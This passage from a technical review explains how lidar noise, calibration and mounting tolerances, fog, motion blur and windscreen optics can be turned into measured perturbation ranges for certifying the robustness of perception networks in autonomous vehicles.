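The robot completed 14 of 15 trials on real bars, which suggests the model was realistic enough for this task. However, Ongan and colleagues don't report the measurements behind the percentages. They also limit the range to 0.3 to 1.5 metres, so the values are not evidence of a vehicle lidar's errors at 50 metres.

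Other studies choose severity levels to compare systems. *A Sensor-Aware Phenomenological Framework for Lidar Degradation Simulation and SLAM Robustness Evaluation* (Felix, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same four levels to three different lidars, with noise of about 1 to 5 cm and 15% to 40% of points removed. It justifies these ranges with general observations and sensor physics, not measurements of each unit. At the most extreme level, one indoor positioning method's error rose from 0.19 to 4.06 metres with one lidar but stayed near 0.09 metres with another. The comparison is useful, but the study does not establish how often such conditions occur for either sensor.

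Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, also provide 27 simulated lidar faults at four levels and say they do not aim to characterise particular hardware. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Robust Global–Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors*, keep noise, delay and dropout fixed and raise the probability of false short returns in steps. This produces a curve of failures against error rate, where an engineer could later look up a measured false-return rate.

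### The region for one point

Suppose the range noise has a standard deviation σ_d and the direction noise has a standard deviation σ_ω, in radians, in each of the two sideways directions. For small angles, the covariance of the point's position is

Σ = σ_d² **ωω**ᵀ + *d*²σ_ω² (*I* − **ωω**ᵀ).

Lidar error has two variance terms, the first along the beam (range noise) and the second across it (direction noise). Only the second grows with distance. *Efficient and Probabilistic Adaptive Voxel Mapping for Accurate Online LiDAR Odometry* (2021) therefore finds that range noise dominates near the sensor and direction noise dominates far away. On a vehicle with several lidars, each needs its own two values, so *NM-LIO* (2026) sets them separately. *LOG-LIO2* (2024) also accounts for the roughness and angle of the surface.

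If the range noise has a standard deviation of 2 cm and the direction error is at most 0.1 degrees, which is close to half the width of the VLP-16's beam, the region at 50 metres is roughly a cylinder around the beam, 12 cm long and 17 cm wide. The length comes from three standard deviations of range noise, or 6 cm, in each direction along the beam. The width comes from the direction limit, which allows an error of 50 m × tan(0.1°), or 8.7 cm, on either side. If 0.1 degrees were instead the standard deviation, the three-sigma limit across the beam would be 26 cm on either side.

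The table compares this cylinder with the smallest sphere that contains it:

| Distance | Limit along the beam | Limit across the beam | Radius of the sphere | Volume of the sphere relative to the cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | ±6 cm | ±1.7 cm | 6.2 cm | 8.9 times |
| 25 m | ±6 cm | ±4.4 cm | 7.4 cm | 2.4 times |
| 50 m | ±6 cm | ±8.7 cm | 10.6 cm | 1.7 times |
| 100 m | ±6 cm | ±17 cm | 18.5 cm | 2.3 times |

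The region is longest along the beam for points up to about 34 metres away, and longest across the beam for points beyond that. A single radius for the entire point cloud fits badly because it would have to be 18.5 cm to cover points at 100 metres, which would let points at 10 metres move sideways by more than ten times their direction error.

*MODISSA* (2021) gives the same 17 cm at 100 metres for a leftover error of 0.1 degrees in the orientation of a vehicle's lidars. This alignment error rotates the whole point cloud together, so it should be represented as a range of sensor poses, like misalignment between lidar and camera.

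Biases make the region lopsided. For a sensor that reads up to 20 cm short on a steep surface, the true point may be up to 26 cm beyond the reported one but only 6 cm in front of it. A fixed error in an individual laser also moves many points together. Including the three calibration errors for each of 16 lasers as shared parameters adds 48 numbers to the budget, however many points the scan contains.

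An engineer can also define the region without assuming a distribution. *Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry with On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level* (2026) starts with upper bounds on the range and direction errors and encloses the possible positions in an ellipsoid. A worst-case certificate needs this kind of region, although the method is meant to bound a vehicle's position error. The engineer still has to justify the two bounds. Three standard deviations would not be enough for a whole cloud, just as they would not be for all the pixels of an image. With 1,024 independent Gaussian range errors per cloud, the limit has to be 6.1 standard deviations, or 12 cm, for only one cloud in a million to exceed it.

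### Why missing and added points need another kind of region

A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates, and a norm ball around it contains only clouds of 1,024 points. If one return is missing, the new cloud is outside the ball at any radius. Software can keep the size fixed by storing the scan as a grid with one range per beam and a special value for no return. But when a return at 50 metres disappears, its entry jumps from 50 to that special value, so a norm ball around the grid would need a very large radius to include the new scan. A budget for such errors is better stated as a number of points that may disappear, appear or move anywhere.

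Losing a few points matters most when an object has few to begin with. In the VLP-16 recording that Rife and Li used, neighbouring beams on a line are about 0.2 degrees apart, and the lines are about 2 degrees apart. At 50 metres, this leaves gaps of about 17 cm between beams and 1.7 metres between lines. A traffic sign 60 cm wide would therefore receive three or four points from one line, or fall between two lines and receive none.

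Adding, removing and shifting points also affect networks differently. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, attacked object detectors in all three ways. For cars in the nuScenes driving dataset, the average precision of one detector, CenterPoint, fell by 3.9% with added points, 15.1% with removed points and 65.5% with shifted points. These figures come from attacks, so they don't predict errors on the road, but they suggest that passing a test for missing points is weak evidence that a detector can handle shifted ones.

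### Which changes point-cloud certificates cover

Randomised smoothing can certify small displacements of all points, but it requires the number of points to stay the same, as *PointGuard* (2021) notes. Its L2 radius has the same drawback as for images. For 1,024 points with independent range noise of 2 cm, the noise vector is about 64 cm long. Certifying that radius with 100,000 samples would require smoothing noise with a standard deviation of at least 17 cm in every coordinate, which could hide the shape of a pedestrian's arm. An object with 100 points would need only 5 cm, although direction errors at long range would raise both standard deviations.

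Bound propagation can use the beam-aligned region more directly. Each range and angle gets an interval, and an extra layer in front of the network converts them to coordinates. This still can't handle a change in the number of points.

PointGuard's certificate covers modified, added and deleted points, and combinations of these. PointGuard classifies many small random subsets of the point cloud and returns the most common class. If an attacker alters only a few points, most subsets contain none of them, so the most common class stays the same no matter how far those points move.

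A simple calculation shows what such a vote can guarantee. Suppose each subset has 16 of 1,024 points, the right class wins at least 95% of the subsets, and no other class wins more than 5%. If *r* points are deleted, a subset of the original cloud avoids all of them with probability

*q* = C(1,024 − *r*, 16) / C(1,024, 16),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. In the worst case, every subset that contained a deleted point had voted for the right class. The right class still wins if 0.95 − (1 − *q*) is greater than 0.05, which holds for up to 136 deleted points. Moved points are worse because they can also add votes for a wrong class, and the limit falls to 37. For added points it is 41.

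*PointCert* (2023) covers the same kinds of change and claims to be the first method to do so with deterministic guarantees. It assigns each point to a group using a fixed rule called a hash function, then takes a vote over the groups' predictions. An added or deleted point can affect only one group, and a moved point at most two.

Both methods limit how many points change, but range noise moves nearly all of them by a few centimetres, so an ordinary lidar scan exceeds their budgets even when every error is small. The methods suit missing and false returns better. If 1% of 1,024 returns went missing independently, as in the simplest part of Ongan and colleagues' model, each cloud would lose about ten points, well within the example's limit of 136. The 40% dropout that Felix and colleagues use would remove about 410, which exceeds that limit. Mixed returns are harder to cover. If a third of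 the points were at edges and 20% of those moved, about 68 points would move, almost twice the limit of 37.

Real point losses are also unlikely to be independent. A dark car door or a pane of glass can remove a whole patch of points, so a dataset with an average loss rate of 1% might include point clouds in which half the object is missing. To set the budget, an engineer needs the distribution of the number of missing, added and displaced points per object, measured at different distances and on different materials.

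## How do calibration and mounting tolerances become a range of sensor poses?

A sensor's pose is its position and orientation, described by three shifts and three angles (roll, pitch and yaw). Calibration estimates these six numbers. A pose budget is a range of these numbers, for example ±0.1 degrees of yaw, and it has to cover both the error in the estimate and any later movement. The best recent method leaves average errors of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 degrees on two common driving datasets, while robustness tests often simulate errors of 1 to 5 degrees.

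### What calibration determines

Intrinsic calibration gives a camera's focal length, principal point (the pixel where the optical axis meets the image) and lens distortion. Extrinsic calibration gives a sensor's pose relative to the vehicle or to another sensor. *Recalibrating the KITTI Dataset Camera Setup for Improved Odometry Accuracy* (Cvišić, Marković and Petrović, 2021) uses nine intrinsic numbers per camera and six extrinsic numbers for every camera except the reference one. KITTI is a public driving dataset recorded in Germany.

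Calibration usually involves photographing a checkerboard with squares of known size. Software finds the corners of the squares and adjusts all the parameters until the model predicts their positions as closely as possible. The remaining distance between predicted and detected corners is the reprojection error. The KITTI team calibrated every day, so they saved time by photographing 12 boards in one picture. With their software, the reprojection error was 0.12 to 0.14 pixels.

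Calibration parameters can be wrong even when the reprojection error is small. When Cvišić and colleagues moved the focal length or the principal point by 10 pixels and refitted the other parameters, the reprojection error grew by less than 0.001 pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an error of 10 pixels in the principal point changes the direction assigned to the image centre by 0.57 degrees, although errors in other parameters may partly compensate. The team then chose the values that gave the best estimates of the car's motion, which raised the reprojection error by about 1% but cut the motion error by up to half.

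*Practical Auto-Calibration for Spatial Scene-Understanding from Crowdsourced Dashcamera Videos* (2020) lists KITTI focal lengths of 960.1 and 959.2 pixels for two groups of recordings. Focal lengths 10 pixels apart were hard to distinguish using the calibration boards, so this 0.9-pixel difference doesn't show whether the lens changed between recordings.

### How a calibrated sensor moves

Sensors operate under different conditions from those in which the factory calibrated them. *RoboCap* (2026) describes this problem in a device whose cameras record the wearer's view. The factory calibrates each unit at room temperature, and the device does not correct for temperature, so heat and mechanical stress degrade the calibration in use. Across 150 deployed units, the misalignment between pairs of cameras followed a normal distribution centred on zero, and correcting the rotation alone removed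 the misalignment.

A vehicle manufacturer would need the same kind of histogram for its own cameras. If none of 150 cameras exceeded a limit, the manufacturer could be 95% confident that at most 2% of the fleet exceeds it.

Very small movements can use up a tolerance. If one end of a 10 cm bracket moves by 0.2 mm, the camera turns by 0.11 degrees. Replacing the windscreen or bumper that holds a sensor can cause a larger change, so the budget depends on whether the sensor is recalibrated after every such repair.

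Vibration changes the pose from frame to frame. *High-Definition 5MP Stereo Vision Sensing for Robotics* (2026) plots the relative roll, pitch and yaw of two cameras mounted 1.2 metres apart on a car, and all three vary considerably during highway driving. The software estimated these angles from the images alone, so part of the variation may be estimation error. Gyroscopes on both cameras could help separate this error from real motion.

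### Measured errors and simulated ones

Researchers often measure extrinsic error by misaligning the sensors in software, in a dataset with a trusted calibration, and checking how closely an algorithm recovers the original pose. *BEVCALIB* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this for lidar and camera with random misalignments of up to 1.5 metres and 20 degrees. Its network left an average error of 2.4 cm and 0.08 degrees on KITTI, and 6.0 cm and 0.3 degrees on nuScenes. On the paper's own dataset, in which the relative pose of the sensors varies, the error was 38 cm and 2.5 degrees.

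The KITTI result is among the smallest published errors, so it is a poor guide to what other vehicles achieve. Four earlier methods that Yuan and colleagues list for the same starting misalignment left errors of 0.28 to 1.44 degrees. The KITTI figures are also averages. The error along one axis averaged 1.5 cm with a spread of 2.9 cm, so some errors must have been several times the average. The reference calibration also contains errors, as Cvišić and colleagues showed, and an algorithm that matches it exactly reproduces them.

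These figures apply to a vehicle that keeps recalibrating its sensors on the road with such an algorithm. Without one, errors from mounting, temperature and repairs remain, and the manufacturer has to measure them separately.

Simulated errors are usually much larger. *Online Target-less Radar-LiDAR-Camera Extrinsic Calibration via Joint Optimization* (2026) simulates calibration drift with random errors of up to 5 degrees and 0.5 metres. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) tested Grace-BEV, a design for networks that combine camera and lidar data in a bird's-eye view. They disturbed yaw and position together at three levels, from 1 degree and 0.1 metres to 5 degrees and 0.5 metres. At every level, Grace-BEV detected objects better than the network it was built on, but the study does not relate the levels to measured misalignment.

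The table converts the rotations into the distance by which they misplace a lidar point 50 metres away:

| Source | What the figures describe | Translation | Rotation | Shift at 50 m from the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, KITTI | Average error after recalibration | 2.4 cm | 0.08° | 0.07 m |
| Yuan and colleagues, nuScenes | Average error after recalibration | 6.0 cm | 0.3° | 0.26 m |
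| Yuan and colleagues, own dataset | Average error after recalibration | 38 cm | 2.5° | 2.2 m |
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulated error in a robustness test | 10 to 50 cm | 1° to 5° | 0.9 to 4.4 m |
| *Online Target-less Radar-LiDAR-Camera Extrinsic Calibration via Joint Optimization* | Simulated drift before recalibration | Up to 50 cm | Up to 5° | Up to 4.4 m |
| Yuan and colleagues | Simulated error before recalibration | Up to 1.5 m | Up to 20° | Up to 18 m |

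Large starting errors make sense for testing a calibration algorithm, because the test has to show whether the algorithm can recover from them. In a test of object detection, they show how the detector performs after a serious fault, such as a knock to the sensor, but not how it performs with the small errors that most vehicles have all the time.

When a vehicle combines lidar and camera data, a rotation error of 0.5 degrees misplaces a lidar point by 0.44 metres at 50 metres. At that distance, an error above 0.34 degrees could move a point from the centre of a traffic sign 60 cm wide to outside the sign. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a rotation error of 0.5 degrees shifts the point in the image by about 9 pixels at any distance. The shift from a translation error shrinks with distance, from 10 pixels at 5 metres to 1 pixel at 50 metres for an error of 5 cm.

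### From calibration errors to an interval

Cocheteux, Moreau and Davoine (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Online Extrinsic Calibration*, show one way to get from calibration errors to a range with stated coverage. Their network estimates each pose parameter several times, with random parts of the network switched off. The mean of these estimates is ŷ and their standard deviation is σ̂. On separate data with a known pose *y*, they compute the score

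*s* = |ŷ − *y*| / σ̂

for every example. For 99% coverage, they sort the scores and pick the value *Q* that about 99% of them do not exceed. The interval for a new estimate is then ŷ ± *Q*σ̂. This technique, called conformal prediction, doesn't require the errors to follow a normal distribution.

On KITTI, the 99% intervals were on average 0.26 degrees wide for roll and 0.29 degrees for yaw, or about ±0.13 and ±0.15 degrees. Cocheteux and colleagues trained and tested the network with simulated misalignments of up to 1 degree and 10 cm. They describe these as the small misalignments most often seen in practice but cite no measurements.

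An engineer could use such intervals as a pose budget, but the guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the ones used to set *Q*. KITTI data cannot establish that for a different car or for a sensor after years of use. The 99% also applies to each parameter separately, so with six parameters, at least one could be outside its interval in up to 6% of cases. Setting *Q* for an interval that fails only once in a million cases requires at least 999,999 examples.

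The recorded test images have pose error, just as they have camera noise. If every camera is within 0.1 degrees of its nominal yaw, the camera that recorded the test images might be off by 0.1 degrees in one direction and a customer's camera by 0.1 degrees in the other. A certificate centred on a recorded image would then have to cover a range of ±0.2 degrees.

### What a small rotation does to the pixels

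With a focal length of *f* pixels, a yaw error of ψ shifts the centre of the image by *f* tan ψ pixels. If the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the yaw error is 0.1 degrees, the shift is 1.7 pixels. That can change a pixel at the edge of a digit by 200 grey levels or more, so an L-infinity ball is as unsuitable here as it is for image rotation.

An L2 ball models these shifts little better. Suppose a traffic-sign crop, taken from the camera image without resizing, contains two vertical edges, each 40 pixels tall with a contrast of 200 grey levels in all three colours. A shift of 1.7 pixels changes the crop by an L2 distance of about 15 on the 0-to-1 scale, more than 25 times the L2 norm of the example camera's daytime noise.

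How much of the shift reaches the classifier depends on how the vehicle places the crop. If a detector finds the sign in the rotated image, the crop moves with the sign. For a sign 64 pixels wide near the image centre, the remaining change in perspective is less than 0.01 pixels, and the detector's position error matters much more. If the vehicle uses lidar or a map to predict where the sign will appear, the whole 1.7-pixel shift enters the crop. Enlarging the crop from 32 to 64 pixels doubles the shift to about 3.5 pixels.

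### Proving robustness over a range of poses

In May 2026, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, published a method that starts from the camera's pose and ends with a proof about the network. A homography is the mapping between two views of the same flat surface. The method has four steps:

1. A closed-form formula finds where each pixel comes from. The homography is *H* = *K*(*R* − *t* *n*ᵀ/*d*)*K*⁻¹, where *K* contains the focal length and principal point, *R* and *t* are the camera's rotation and shift, and *n* and *d* give the direction and distance of the surface. For a pure yaw of ψ, a pixel in column *u* of the new image comes from column

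   *u*₀ = *x*_c + *f* · [*f* sin ψ + (*u* − *x*_c) cos ψ] / [*f* cos ψ − (*u* − *x*_c) sin ψ]

   of the original, where *x*_c is the column of the principal point. A similar formula gives the row. The new pixel value is a weighted average of the four original pixels nearest to that position.
2. Straight lines enclose the pixel value. As the yaw changes, a pixel on a traffic sign may go from black to white to grey. The software divides the pose range into pieces, calculates the value at sample poses, and fits a line below and a line above the samples in each piece. Between samples, the true value may still cross a line.
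3. A Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change, corrects the lines. Suppose a lower line is too high by 0.01 at one end of a 0.1-degree piece and by 0.03 at the other, and this error can change by at most 2 per degree. Inside the piece, it cannot exceed (0.01 + 0.03)/2 + 2 × 0.1/2 = 0.12. Halving the piece halves the second term, so the software keeps splitting until it knows the largest error to within a set tolerance. It then moves the line down far enough to be safe.
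4. A verifier called VENUS receives the corrected bounds for all the pixels and checks whether any image within them changes the class. Durand and colleagues modified it to accept lines as well as fixed intervals. The bounds are therefore functions of the same pose, which excludes many, but not all, of the impossible images that a box would contain.

The method assumes a flat scene, known lens distortion and no objects that block the view as the camera moves. A traffic sign is flat, but the trees behind it are not, so a sideways camera movement shifts them differently from the sign. For pure rotation, the formula is exact even for scenes with depth. The method also treats the focal length and principal point as known, so it omits the intrinsic errors that Cvišić and colleagues found hard to detect. It must also fill in pixels that enter from outside the original image, for example with black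 or a reflection of the image.

### Results and real tolerances

The team tested 100 images from each of three datasets, with separate ranges of 0 to 5 degrees for roll, pitch and yaw and 0 to 1 metre for movement along each axis. On traffic signs, the verifier proved none of the cases robust in any of the six tests. It ran out of time on 178 cases, and verification took about an hour and a half on average. On handwritten digits, the proven share ranged from 5% for pitch to 73% for sideways movement.

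The traffic-sign result is weak evidence about pose errors in particular, because the same competition networks had already failed most of their norm-ball tests. Replacing the black filling with a reflection of the image didn't change the result, so artificial borders probably didn't cause it.

The angles are also hard to compare with a real camera's tolerance, because Durand and colleagues estimated the focal lengths to make the angles reasonable and similar across datasets. They report that the formula breaks down only at yaw angles of 72 degrees or more, which implies a focal length of at least 3.1 times half the image width, or about 98 pixels for a 64-pixel crop. With a 98-pixel focal length, a yaw of 5 degrees shifts the centre by 8.6 pixels, about as much as a yaw of 0.5 degrees with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The tested range may therefore be closer to real tolerances than it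 appears, though it is still about six times the average error on KITTI.

The movements of up to 1 metre are less realistic because no camera mount shifts that far, although that range could represent uncertainty about the vehicle's position in its lane. The published translation formulas also appear to treat each image as a view of the ground, so sideways movement shears it. A sign facing the camera would shift without shearing, which the general formula can represent if *n* and *d* describe the sign's surface.

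The same study includes a classifier that tells pilots whether the runway is visible. The verifier certified 16% of the test images for translations of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. Such a rotation can change the image much more than the translation. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, 1 degree shifts the image by 17 pixels, while 10 cm shifts a point 100 metres away by only 1 pixel. The classifier was not trained for robustness, and neither percentage indicates how many images would pass at a measured mounting tolerance. The certified share could be much higher for smaller angles. On handwritten digits, the verifier certified no images for a yaw range of 10 degrees, 25% for 5 degrees and 76% for 1 degree.

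*Abstract Rendering* (2025) calculates the lowest and highest value of every pixel over a set of camera poses without assuming that the scene is flat. It needs a three-dimensional model of the scene made of many small Gaussian blobs, and its bounds become loose when the blobs' depth order is uncertain. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) mentions another option, which is to represent the camera's geometry as a neural network and verify it together with the network that uses the image.

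### Smoothing over camera motion

An earlier line of work applies randomised smoothing to the camera's pose. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, give the camera many small random movements, generate the image for each and combine the classifier's predictions. If the movement along one axis has standard deviation σ, the result stays the same for every movement along that axis smaller than

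*R* = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)],

where *p*_A is a lower bound on the probability of the leading class and *p*_B an upper bound on that of the runner-up.

The radius is in metres or degrees, so an engineer can compare it directly with a mounting tolerance. A radius in these units also avoids the problem that smoothing has with pixel noise, whose length grows with the number of pixels. With 1,000 random movements and 99% confidence, as in the 2022 experiments, the radius can reach about 2.6σ. Random rotations with a standard deviation of about 0.04 degrees would therefore cover a yaw error of ±0.1 degrees, if the classifier gave the same answer for nearly all of them.

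The experiments used MetaRoom, a simulated room of 3 by 3 metres with one of 20 objects on a table. For movements of up to 10 cm towards or away from the object, the best smoothed classifiers were certifiably correct on 81.7% of the test images. The rotation tests covered up to 7 degrees of roll and 2.5 degrees of pitch or yaw. These movements are about 10,000 times as large as the example ranges in the competition's MetaRoom problems. However, those problems require a deterministic proof, and smoothing gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

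The smoothed classifier is hard to run in a vehicle because it needs a dense coloured point cloud of the whole scene to generate an image for each random movement. A simulated room can provide one, but a vehicle approaching an unfamiliar junction usually doesn't have one. In *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) reduced this burden by adding the random noise to the pixels instead of the pose. They divide the range of camera movement into steps small enough to account for every value a pixel can take, then certify the steps together. This reached about 80% certified accuracy with 30% as many generated images. One version needs only the point cloud from a single frame, which a vehicle with lidar could record, but it uses an approximation to choose the step size.

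*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) also takes a probabilistic approach, for a robot that acts on camera images. It draws poses from a box of three rotations and three shifts, records the largest change in the robot's actions, and uses conformal prediction to set a limit on that change. The limit applies to a new pose drawn in the same way, so a rare pose inside the box can still cause a much larger change. To use the limit for a fleet of vehicles, an engineer would have to draw the poses from the measured distribution of mounting errors.

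## How can fog, blur and lighting be given measured ranges?

Fog, blur and changes in light can alter most of an image's pixel values, some by 100 grey levels or more, so they need a parameter range instead of a norm ball, as rotations do. The engineer picks a physical model that turns a clear image into a disturbed one using a few parameters, bounds those parameters from the ODD and from measurements, and certifies the network for every image the model can produce within those bounds. The proof doesn't cover images the model can't produce, so both the model and the ranges must be accurate.

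### Fog and visibility

Fog weakens the light from a sign and adds scattered daylight. The usual model for a point at distance *d* is

*I* = *J* e^(−β*d*) + *A*(1 − e^(−β*d*)),

where *J* is the light the camera would receive in clear air, *A* is the brightness of the fog itself, and β measures how strongly the fog scatters light per metre. Meteorologists define visibility *V* as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. Setting e^(−β*V*) to 0.05 gives β = ln(20)/*V*, or about 3/*V*.

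If the ODD allows driving down to a visibility of 50 metres, β can be as high as 0.06 per metre. A sign 30 metres away then keeps e^(−1.8) of its contrast, or about 17%. At 10 metres it keeps 55%. The contrast range therefore depends on the distance at which the camera recorded each reference image and on how accurately the vehicle measures visibility. If the instrument reads 50 metres when the true value is 40, the sign at 30 metres keeps only 11%.

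The fog model describes light, so the engineer should apply it before the tone curve. Take a sign with dark digits at 2% of full scale and a white background at 60%, in fog with a brightness of 50%. With the tone curve from the noise example, the digits and background are 159 grey levels apart in clear air and 17 in the fog. Applying the fog model directly to the processed grey levels would give a difference of 26, which makes the sign seem easier to read than it is.

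The range for *A* can come from photographs of fog in daylight, for example from the part of the image just above the horizon. Multiplying *A* by the fog's share of the light makes the formula nonlinear, but substituting *t* = e^(−β*d*) and *c* = *A*(1 − *t*) gives *I* = *tJ* + *c*, where *c* lies between *A*_min(1 − *t*) and *A*_max(1 − *t*). The model and these limits are linear in *t* and *c*, so a verifier can treat the fog as an extra layer in front of the tone curve and the network. A colour image needs one *c* for each channel.

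The formula assumes uniform fog and daylight. At night, the vehicle's headlights illuminate the sign, so the light crosses the fog twice and only 2.7% of it gets through in the 30-metre example. Droplets close to the vehicle also scatter light from the headlights back into the camera, adding a bright veil that depends on where the lamps are. The model leaves out this backscatter, the glow around lamps and any water on the windscreen. A range measured in daylight therefore doesn't justify a certificate for night driving.

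### DeepCert

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) took an early step towards such ranges in *DeepCert*. They argued that small changes in a norm ball often matter little to an image classifier, and built a tool that measures how much haze, blur or contrast change a network withstands. Each disturbance has a level between 0 and 1. For haze, the level is the share of each pixel that the haze colour replaces, which equals 1 − e^(−β*d*) in the fog model. For blur, the level is proportional to the width of a Gaussian kernel. For contrast, a level of 0.5 turns every value below a quarter of full scale black and every value above three quarters white. The tool repeatedly halves the interval between a harmless level and a harmful one until it is narrow enough.

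Paterson and colleagues trained six networks on German speed-limit signs, using 32 × 32 pixel colour images in seven classes. The network that was most accurate on clear images, at 98.8%, was less accurate than another at haze levels above about 0.7. For a sign 30 metres away, that level corresponds to a visibility of about 75 metres. The ranking also depended on the type of disturbance, and one network performed fairly well in haze but poorly when the contrast changed. They suggest that a vehicle with a haze sensor could switch between networks.

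Most of these results come from tests at individual levels. The tool produces proofs only for haze, and the team applied them to the two smallest networks, which classified 81.6% and 84.7% of test images correctly. For all 30 images checked, the proof and the tests gave the same smallest harmful level. The table lists four of the published images, with haze levels converted to visibility for a sign 30 metres away. Each cell gives the value for the first network, then the second.

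| Image | Smallest harmful L-infinity radius (grey levels) | Smallest harmful haze level | Equivalent visibility at 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 / 1.5 | 0.623 / 0.525 | 92 m / 121 m |
| 114 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.451 / 0.225 | 150 m / 353 m |
| 52 | 1.5 / 2.6 | 0.830 / 0.654 | 51 m / 85 m |
| 3 | 2.6 / 2.6 | 0.764 / 0.713 | 62 m / 72 m |

The second network has the larger norm-ball radius for images 4 and 52, but the first tolerates more haze on both. Visibility of 50 metres gives a haze level of about 0.83 at a distance of 30 metres, which neither network would withstand on any of these images. The level at 10 metres is 0.45, which is harmful in two of the eight cases. The conversions are probably optimistic because the tool applies haze to processed pixel values, and the haze colour was not measured.

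Paterson and colleagues also found that the 50 km/h class appeared almost unaffected by haze. Both of their best networks assign a uniformly haze-coloured image to that class, so they still classify a 50 km/h sign correctly when haze hides it completely. A certificate over a range that includes such complete haze would be useless for that class. The engineer has to end the range where the sign stops being readable and have the vehicle treat anything beyond it as an unread sign.

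### Motion blur

If a camera with a focal length of *f* pixels rotates at ω radians per second during an exposure of *T* seconds, a point near the image centre smears over

*L* = *f* ω *T* pixels.

A vehicle that turns 90 degrees in three seconds rotates at 30 degrees, or 0.52 radians, per second. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, this rotation blurs the image by 0.5 pixels for an exposure of 1 millisecond, 5.2 pixels for 10 milliseconds and 16 pixels for 30 milliseconds. A sign 60 cm wide spans 20 pixels at 30 metres, so the 10-millisecond exposure smears each edge over about a quarter of the sign's width.

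Driving straight ahead also blurs signs at the roadside. At 20 metres per second, a sign 30 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side drifts across the image at 89 pixels per second, which adds 0.9 pixels of blur in a 10-millisecond exposure. At 10 metres ahead, the drift adds 8 pixels, though the sign then appears three times as wide. All these quantities can be measured, because the camera records its exposure time and a gyroscope records the rotation. An engineer can compute *L* for every frame of a long drive and set the budget from the distribution of *L*.

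The blur length must next become an input that a verifier accepts. *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) does this with a kernel, a small grid of weights that replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. As a strength *z* rises from 0 to 1, the kernel gradually changes from leaving the image unchanged to blurring it fully. For motion blur over three pixels, the central weight is 1 − 2*z*/3 and the weight on each side is *z*/3. Each blurred pixel is then a linear function of *z*. An added first layer computes these pixels, so the verifier analyses a network whose only input is *z*.

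This makes proofs much easier. The team tested 50 photographs on ResNet18, an image network with 11.7 million parameters, and no query ran out of time. For motion blur with a three-pixel kernel at full strength, the verifier proved 35 to 42 of the 50 cases robust, depending on the direction of the motion. With a nine-pixel kernel, it proved 17 to 21. Sharpening had less effect, and the verifier still proved 40 cases with the largest kernel. An older method gives each pixel an independent interval from its darkest to its brightest neighbour, which covers every kernel with weights between 0 and 1. It proved no cases robust on any of the networks, mostly because those intervals include images that the networks misclassify.

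For short blurs along a row of pixels, *z* corresponds directly to the distance moved. A steady movement of *L* pixels, with *L* between 1 and 3, gives the central pixel a weight of 1/*L* and splits the rest equally between its two neighbours. This is the three-pixel kernel with *z* = 1.5(1 − 1/*L*), so a blur of 2 pixels has a strength of 0.75. Longer blurs don't match the published kernels this way. At half strength, the nine-pixel kernel produces a sharp image with a faint smear over it, which a steadily moving camera would not record. An engineer could fix this by blending the three-pixel kernel into the five-pixel one, then the five-pixel one into the seven-pixel one, and certifying each blend separately.

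The ResNet18 photographs are 32 pixels wide, so a three-pixel blur covers 9% of their width. The same share of the 20-pixel sign is 1.9 pixels, which limits the exposure to 3.6 milliseconds in the turn described above. Blur, like fog, mixes light before the tone curve is applied. Vibration can also blur the image along a curved path, which no straight kernel matches.

### Lenses and windscreens

Optical blur varies between cameras, and production tolerances can supply its range. The best example is an infrared wildfire detector for aircraft, built by the defence company Elbit Systems, which Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) verified in *veriFIRE*. A distant fire appears smaller than a pixel, so the sensor's optics determine how its light spreads over the neighbouring pixels. The sensor's manufacturer supplied a function that gives this spread over 5 × 5 pixels, with a blur parameter that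 varies between units. Laboratory measurements had shown that the function's error is negligible compared with the sensor noise.

The certified range has four parameters: the fire's horizontal and vertical position within a pixel, its intensity and the blur parameter. The detector's score must stay above the alarm threshold throughout this range. The lowest intensity is one the detector handled satisfactorily in simulations, and the highest comes from sensor and manufacturing limits. Verification tools could not process the manufacturer's function directly, so the team trained a small network to imitate it and connected that network to the detector.

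The verifier proved 548 of 2,011 cases, found counterexamples for 212 and reached the four-hour limit on 1,251. (The description of the experiment also gives a total of 1,698 cases.) An average proof took more than two hours, even with only four parameters and a detector of about 92,000 weights. The limits on blur and intensity are confidential, so outsiders cannot check them. The proofs also concern the imitation network, whose error was below the sensor noise on the validation samples, but nobody has yet verified that over the whole range.

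Vehicle cameras usually sit behind a windscreen, whose tolerances are less useful for this purpose. According to *Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms* (2023), the industry measures either refractive power (how strongly the glass acts as a weak lens) or the modulation transfer function (MTF, how much contrast survives at each level of detail). Refractive power does not capture some errors, such as oblique astigmatism, which blurs the scene in one direction. The MTF of the windscreen alone does not determine how the windscreen and the camera lens perform together.

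Refractive power gives a rough estimate of the blur from simple defocus. A windscreen of 0.1 dioptres in front of a lens with a 3 mm opening spreads a point over about 0.0003 radians, or 0.3 pixels at a focal length of 1,000 pixels. At a telephoto focal length of 5,000 pixels, the spread is 1.5 pixels. A windscreen could meet a limit on refractive power and still have astigmatism that blurs the vertical strokes of a digit more than the horizontal ones.

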